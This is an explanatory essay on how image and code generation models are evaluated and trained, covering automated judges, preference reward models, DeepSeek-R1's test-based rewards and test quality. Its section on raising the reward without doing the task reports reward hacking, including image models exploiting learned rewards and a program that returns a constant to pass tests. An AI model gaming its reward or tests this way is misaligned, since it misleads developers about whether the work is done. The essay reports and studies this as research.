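Automated judges are poor at this kind of inspection. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its pass rate on earlier models roughly matched the 3.3% given by human judges. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could detect progress, but it greatly overstated how much of the work a client would accept.

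*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a similar comparison by OpenAI, produced much more favorable results. It tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The best models were approaching the quality of the experts' work the same month that Manus scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. GDPval covers work that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, while the index uses whole projects that take people more than twice as long.

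Both tests compare AI with professionals, but the best models came close to matching the professionals in one and failed almost every task in the other. The choice of tasks can therefore change a result by far more than the few points that separate pixels from code in the study by Lin and colleagues. A comparison of design and software would need equally difficult projects as well as equally strict clients.

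### The same work under different metrics

The choice of metric can also change which model looks best, even when the tasks and models stay the same. Lin and colleagues calculated FID for the figures in their test that had real counterparts. GPT Image 1 had the best (lowest) score, 77.3, and Gemini 3 Pro's code had one of the weaker scores, 107.7. On the strict question test, however, GPT Image 1 passed 43.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro passed 77.9%. Using FID alone would have made a pixel model look best and hidden code's advantage in accuracy.

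Preferences and checklists also give different results for office work. Anthropic lists two scores for each model on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon met nearly the same share of the requirements, 61.2% and 61.8%. But their Elo ratings were 1800 and 1611, so on the usual scale Opus 5.5 would win about 75% of direct comparisons. The comparisons evidently depend on something the checklist doesn't measure, which might be appearance, clarity or some aspect of accuracy.

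The choice of metric can also make progress look sudden. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps may come from how researchers score the answers. By changing the metric, they could make abilities seem to appear suddenly in vision models as well as language models.

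Suppose four successive models draw the bars of a chart with errors of 10%, 8%, 6% and 4%. The models improve steadily if we measure the size of the error. But on a test that accepts only charts with errors below 5%, the first three score 0% and the fourth scores 100%.

Researchers often score code as all-or-nothing but images by votes or partial credit, so code could seem to improve more suddenly even if both improved at the same rate. All-or-nothing scoring can make progress on images look just as sudden, as it did on GenExam.

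Not every jump depends on the metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. This threshold is real but concerns only one kind of problem. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that smoother metrics remove some jumps but not all. A jump can matter to users even when the underlying progress is smooth, since someone who needs a chart accurate to within 5% can't use any of the first three models.

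### Differences that remain

On these shared tasks, image generation does not have the lead that many people gave it in 2022. Writing code is more accurate for scientific figures and for edits with hidden consequences, while generating pixels directly gives slightly better-looking results. But charts suit code unusually well, because a short program can specify the whole result. Generating pixels might well work better for portraits, and a code model that draws good diagrams could still write poor payment software.

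The comparisons also don't cover models from 2022. The oldest image model that Lin and colleagues tested is from 2025, when language models were already much better at programming. The original Codex model of 2021 might have drawn far worse diagrams than Gemini 3 Pro does. Nobody seems to have run the experiment with the image and code models that people were comparing when the impression formed.

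Differences in training also complicate the comparison. Even Nano Banana Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which share an underlying model, were then trained differently, and Google may have put more effort into one than the other. If companies put more training effort into code because it is valuable, as Karpathy argues, the same effort might have improved image models' diagrams just as much.

Difficulty is the hardest thing to equalize. Matching design and software projects by how long they take professionals may not equalize it for models, because on the Remote Labor Index, models' success rates don't fall as human time rises. The Center for AI Safety reports that current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A logo and a web page that each took a designer ten hours may therefore differ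 greatly in difficulty for an AI.

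## How checkable output affects training

When developers train a model on its own attempts, they can score code by running it, but they mostly score pictures with a second model that predicts what people would like. Both methods are automatic, so developers can score millions of pictures without paying anyone to look at them. But passing a good test suite with a broken program seems harder than raising the picture score without improving the pictures.

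### Rewards from votes

To train on preferences, developers first show people two pictures made from the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, which gives each picture a number *r*, so that its scores predict the votes:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

If picture A scores 2 and picture B scores 1, the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose A. The penalty for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the voter's choice. It is 0.31 if the voter chose A and 1.31 if the voter chose B, so surprising votes move the scores more. Once the scores predict votes well, the developers have the image model draw new pictures and adjust the model to raise *r*.

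Preference arenas use the same formula for Elo ratings, but on a different scale, where one unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points. Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, the reward model shares a weakness with the arenas, which is that one picture still wins when both are wrong.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena's website. At 11 seconds per choice, the average in the eye-tracking experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, those votes took people about 15,000 hours. The researchers used the reward model and some automatic checklists to train the image model FLUX.2 dev. An AI judge preferred the result to the original FLUX.2 dev 54% of the time when the reward model had learned from 10,000 votes, 61% with 100,000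 and only 64% with the full set.

### Rewards from tests

A verifiable reward is a training signal computed by an automatic check. For code, the model writes several programs for a problem, and software runs each against a set of tests. In the simplest version, a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes training on such rewards as the major new stage that language-model developers added in 2025.

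Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a public example from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their method compares each attempt with others at the same problem by calculating its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes eight programs and two pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing program has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the two passing programs more likely and the tokens in the other six less likely. To keep the model from changing too quickly, training also limits how much a single update can gain from any attempt and adds a penalty, called the KL penalty, for moving away from an earlier version of the model.

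Rare successes have the largest effect. If only one of the eight programs passes, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven pass, each has an advantage of +0.38. If none or all of them pass, every reward equals the mean and there is no signal. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time will fail all eight attempts in 10% of groups, while one that solves it 0.5% of the time will do so in 96%. A model therefore learns very little from problems it almost never solves, even when the tests are easy to run.

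DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero almost entirely this way, on mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. If people had spent nine minutes checking each one, as the students did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the checking would have taken about 800,000 hours. DeepSeek puts the computing cost at $202,000, not including the cost of training the base model it started from.

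### What DeepSeek gained

R1-Zero's accuracy on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. For code, the closest comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base model but had more conventional training afterward. The final model, R1, was trained with worked examples and rewards from tests, with rewards from preferences added near the end.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
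|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (competition problems) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (contest rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real projects) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (edits to existing code) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |

The gains were large on competition problems and small on repairs to real software. DeepSeek attributes the difference to its limited use of software engineering tests, which take a long time to run and would have slowed training. The time needed for checking therefore seems to have affected which coding skills improved, even though a machine did the checking in both cases.

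Rewarding only correct answers also made R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered coding scores in a test on a smaller model. DeepSeek's poor score on Aider Polyglot shows that practice on self-contained problems doesn't automatically carry over to editing someone else's code.

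### How good the tests need to be

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) studied how the quality of tests affects what a model learns. It used a simpler method than reinforcement learning, in which DeepSeek-V3 wrote problems, programs and tests, and a smaller model learned to imitate the programs that passed.

In the basic version, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tests from the problem description alone. Also giving DeepSeek-V3 a candidate program and the first set of tests, and instructing it to target unusual inputs, raised the trained model's average pass@1 by about 3 points. Having DeepSeek-V3 write tests that at least one of several candidate programs would fail added another point.

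Using more tests of the same kind helped less. Going from one test to two raised pass@1 by 3 points, but adding a third and fourth lowered it. The stricter filter removed many of the harder problems, and in a separate comparison, a model trained on more hard problems scored 6 points higher than one trained on more easy ones.

Models also generally did better when the researchers accepted programs that passed 60% to 80% of the tests instead of requiring 100%. Relaxing the threshold, or having a language model judge the programs instead, improved pass@1 by 2 to 4 points. Relaxing the threshold helped only if the tests were good. On one difficult benchmark, lowering it to 70% raised the score by a point with the more thorough tests but reduced it by half a point with the basic ones.

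Failed programs were useful partly because many of the tests were poor. Programmers who reviewed the basic tests for 300 problems judged only 21% of the test sets correct and complete, and another 54% correct but incomplete. Of the programs that had failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Correctness still mattered. When the researchers trained two models on the same problems, the one trained on mostly correct programs scored 3 points higher than the one trained on programs that failed nearly every test.

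*SERA* (2026) found less benefit from checking when training coding agents on examples of other agents' work. Four thresholds, from no checking to strict checking, produced similar results with up to 7,400 examples. The differences were not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.066), but the estimated effect was fairly large, so this is only weak evidence that checking makes no difference.

A model that imitates a failed program can still learn from the parts that work. In reinforcement learning, the test result determines whether the whole attempt becomes more or less likely, so bad tests could do more harm than in imitation. DeepSeek filtered the tests for the competition problems it collected. It used programs known to be correct to discard faulty tests, then kept the tests that exposed errors in programs known to be wrong.

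### Image models trained on automatic checks

Machines can check some requirements for pictures too. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the same group-relative update, using GenEval's detector to supply the rewards. Models of this type turn their starting noise into a picture by a fixed calculation, so *Flow-GRPO* added randomness at each step to give the model alternatives to learn from. It also cut the steps per training picture from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times as fast.

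The rewards gave partial credit. For counting, the reward was 1 minus the error divided by the requested number, so an image with three giraffes instead of four scored 0.75. For lettering, it was 1 minus the share of characters that would need editing. If Willison had asked for a banner reading "FOREST FESTIVAL", the one that read "FOREST FIVAL" would have scored 0.8, because it lacks three of the 15 characters. Rewards like these show progress as well as success, which Keles argued a useful check has to do.

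| Requirement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval overall | 63% | 95% |
| Number of objects | 50% | 95% |
| Position of objects | 24% | 99% |
| Specified lettering | 59% | 92% |

The trained model also improved on requests unlike those in its training. It had trained on pictures with two to four objects, but its success rate on pictures with five or six rose from 13% to 48%. Its overall score on kinds of objects not used in training rose from 64% to 90%.

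The same checks produced both the rewards and these scores, so the model may partly have learned what GenEval's detector accepts. Kamath and colleagues found that the detector's judgments can differ from people's quite often. But position scores also rose on a separate benchmark with different objects and relationships, which would be unlikely if the model had only learned the detector's quirks.

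These gains support verifier's law better than a comparison between code and pictures can, because they happened within one image model and so can't be explained by differences between the two industries. They also suggest that "pictures" is too broad a category to predict what a model will learn. Developers can automate rewards for a bear's position in a picture as fully as for a sorting program's output, but they can't do the same for the bear's charm.

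### Training a model to check pictures

A more general checker would let developers reward models for meeting requirements that an object detector can't check. *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could do this kind of checking in 2025. Its benchmark has 3,594 true-or-false questions about whether a picture or sequence of pictures meets a requirement. People answered 93.2% correctly and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 74.5%, where guessing would score 50%. People could almost always tell whether a path through a maze was valid, while no model got more than 59% of those questions right. But several models were better than people at telling whether a typeset formula matched its code.

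The researchers then trained their own checker, OmniVerifier-7B. To get examples with known answers, they started with matching pictures and descriptions, then either altered the description or had a model repaint part of the picture so that the two no longer matched. Programmers do something similar when they plant bugs in a program to evaluate its tests. Training raised the checker's score from 57.0% to 65.3%, with large gains on whether requested objects were present but none on static physics, such as whether a reflection was plausible.

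Suppose a quarter of an image model's pictures are good and a checker makes errors equally often on good and bad ones. At 65.3% accuracy, only 39% of the pictures it accepts would be good. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, the share would be 49%, and with human accuracy, 82%. Newer models are probably better checkers, but in 2025 a general visual check was far less reliable than a decent test suite.

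Zhang and colleagues also used OmniVerifier to find faults in a picture, then had an image model correct them, over several rounds. This raised scores by 3.7 points on one benchmark and 4.3 on another. The image model did not change; the scores rose because each picture was revised, as a coding agent revises a program after an error message. The 2025 version of *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* leaves using the checker in training to future work, and a follow-up, *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), describes universal checking of visual results as still at an early stage.

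### Raising the reward without doing the task

Reward hacking can occur in image generation even when the reward comes from a strict check. Without the KL penalty, the *Flow-GRPO* model reached 95% on GenEval, but its score on a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, its GenEval score was just as high and its quality score was 4.01, though training took longer. When the model was trained on predicted preferences without the penalty, its pictures looked good but converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced almost the same picture.

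Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small image model on several rewards and compared the results. A reward based on human preferences led to oversaturated colors, while rewards for showing the requested objects led to plain scenes with the objects in the middle. All of the rewards led to malformed pictures, with defects such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

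The researchers then tested eight reward models on 202 pairs of pictures, each containing one malformed picture and one that was not. The preference-based reward from the training experiment scored the better picture higher in only 108 pairs, about what chance would produce. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. These rewards therefore do little to train a model to draw a tennis racket correctly. Adding a reward that penalized malformed pictures raised realism in every training run. When the original reward had favored aesthetic appeal, the addition usually caused some loss of that appeal.

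Ban and colleagues ran into the same problem with their much larger reward model. When they trained FLUX.2 dev on predicted preferences alone, the reward kept rising while quality leveled off and then fell. Even the best version beat the original in only 51% of comparisons by one AI judge and 42% by another. Adding checklists of each prompt's requirements helped, but the model still put unrequested, garbled writing on a napkin and drew photorealistic scenes when asked for a storybook illustration.

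The researchers built detectors for these two faults. If a detector finds one, it cancels any positive reward for appeal, but a picture gets no extra reward for avoiding the fault. When they added such a reward, the trained model won 53% of its comparisons instead of 63%, perhaps because it had another score to exploit. The final version combined models trained with and without the detectors. It gained 69 Elo points in votes on Arena, so people should prefer it to the original about 60% of the time. Most of the researchers work for the company that runs Arena, but the voters didn't know which model had made which picture.

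The group-relative update can amplify noise in a learned reward. If two of eight pictures score 0.801 and the other six score 0.800, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as when two of eight programs pass, +1.73 for the top two and −0.58 for the rest. A difference that may be noise then changes the model as much as the difference between working and broken code. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) tries to reduce this problem by comparing the pictures in a group with each other and rewarding each for the share of comparisons it wins.

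Programs can also pass tests without solving the problem. The function that should return the larger of two numbers could always return 5 and still pass the tests with 3 and 5 in either order. In training, this program would earn the same reward as a correct one, and it is even easier to write. Wen and colleagues may have seen something similar in their disputed experiment, which rewarded programs for passing only the two easiest tests.

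A developer who notices the constant 5 can add a test with 8 and 2. Image developers can also add detectors for faults they notice, as Ban and colleagues did, but each detector is another model that makes mistakes. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning and code because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. In one run that rewarded predicted helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. Image developers can't avoid learned rewards as easily because many qualities people want in a picture have no other automatic score.

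### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether training on verifiable rewards teaches models to solve new problems or makes them succeed more often on problems they could already solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, code and problems with pictures, before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem.

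An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only the first.

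Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' mathematics scores. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for 25 very hard problems that one original model had solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24. They found the same pattern on three code benchmarks, where passing every test by luck is much less likely. The original models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's worked solutions solved more problems than before, even when allowed many attempts.

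The group-relative update may explain part of this. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 85% of groups, so the model learns little from that problem while it improves on others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities if the training follows a curriculum. Starting with easier problems could help by ensuring that some attempts succeed before the model moves on to hard ones.

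DeepSeek disagrees with Yue and colleagues less than the dispute suggests. It credits reinforcement learning with new strategies, such as rechecking earlier steps, but also says the base model already had considerable potential for reasoning. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggest that larger-scale training or practice over many rounds with an environment might do more. Coding agents of late 2026 work over many rounds, so results from single-answer models in early 2025 may not apply to them.

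For someone using the model, the distinction between new abilities and greater reliability often matters less than it sounds. A person with no tests can't pick the one working program out of 256, so a model that succeeds on the first attempt is more useful as well as more impressive. Reliability can also make longer tasks feasible. On a twenty-step task, a model that gets each step right half the time will succeed about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in 36% of attempts. A more reliable agent might therefore complete tasks that the original model would never have finished in practice, even if the original could already do every step.

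### Data, investment and demand

Code models were improving before training on test results became common. Most of Codex's lead over GPT-3 on HumanEval came from learning to predict public code, and further training on correct functions added less. In this early case, the supply of training code seems to have mattered more than feedback on whether programs worked.

Data also makes later training against tests possible. DeepSeek's base model had been trained on a lot of code and mathematics, which by the company's account allowed it to produce plausible attempts that could be used in reinforcement learning. Without that data, nearly every group of eight programs would have failed, leaving nothing to learn from. But plentiful data can't fully explain code's rise relative to images, because image models also had enormous datasets.

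Commercial demand is harder to separate from checkability. Companies sell coding tools, so they have good reason to build training environments for code, as Karpathy points out. But demand alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's results well. Businesses need repairs to real software far more than solutions to contest puzzles, yet R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 30 points on the puzzles in LiveCodeBench and by only 7 on the repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The puzzles had quick tests, which may explain the larger gain, but they may also have been easier to improve on for other reasons.

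By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was above 80%, so slow tests did not hold back progress for long. Companies that expect to earn money from a skill can pay for more computers to run tests and for people to write better ones. They can also pay for votes on images, and Arena collected millions, but Ban and colleagues still needed checklists to turn those votes into a clearly better image model.
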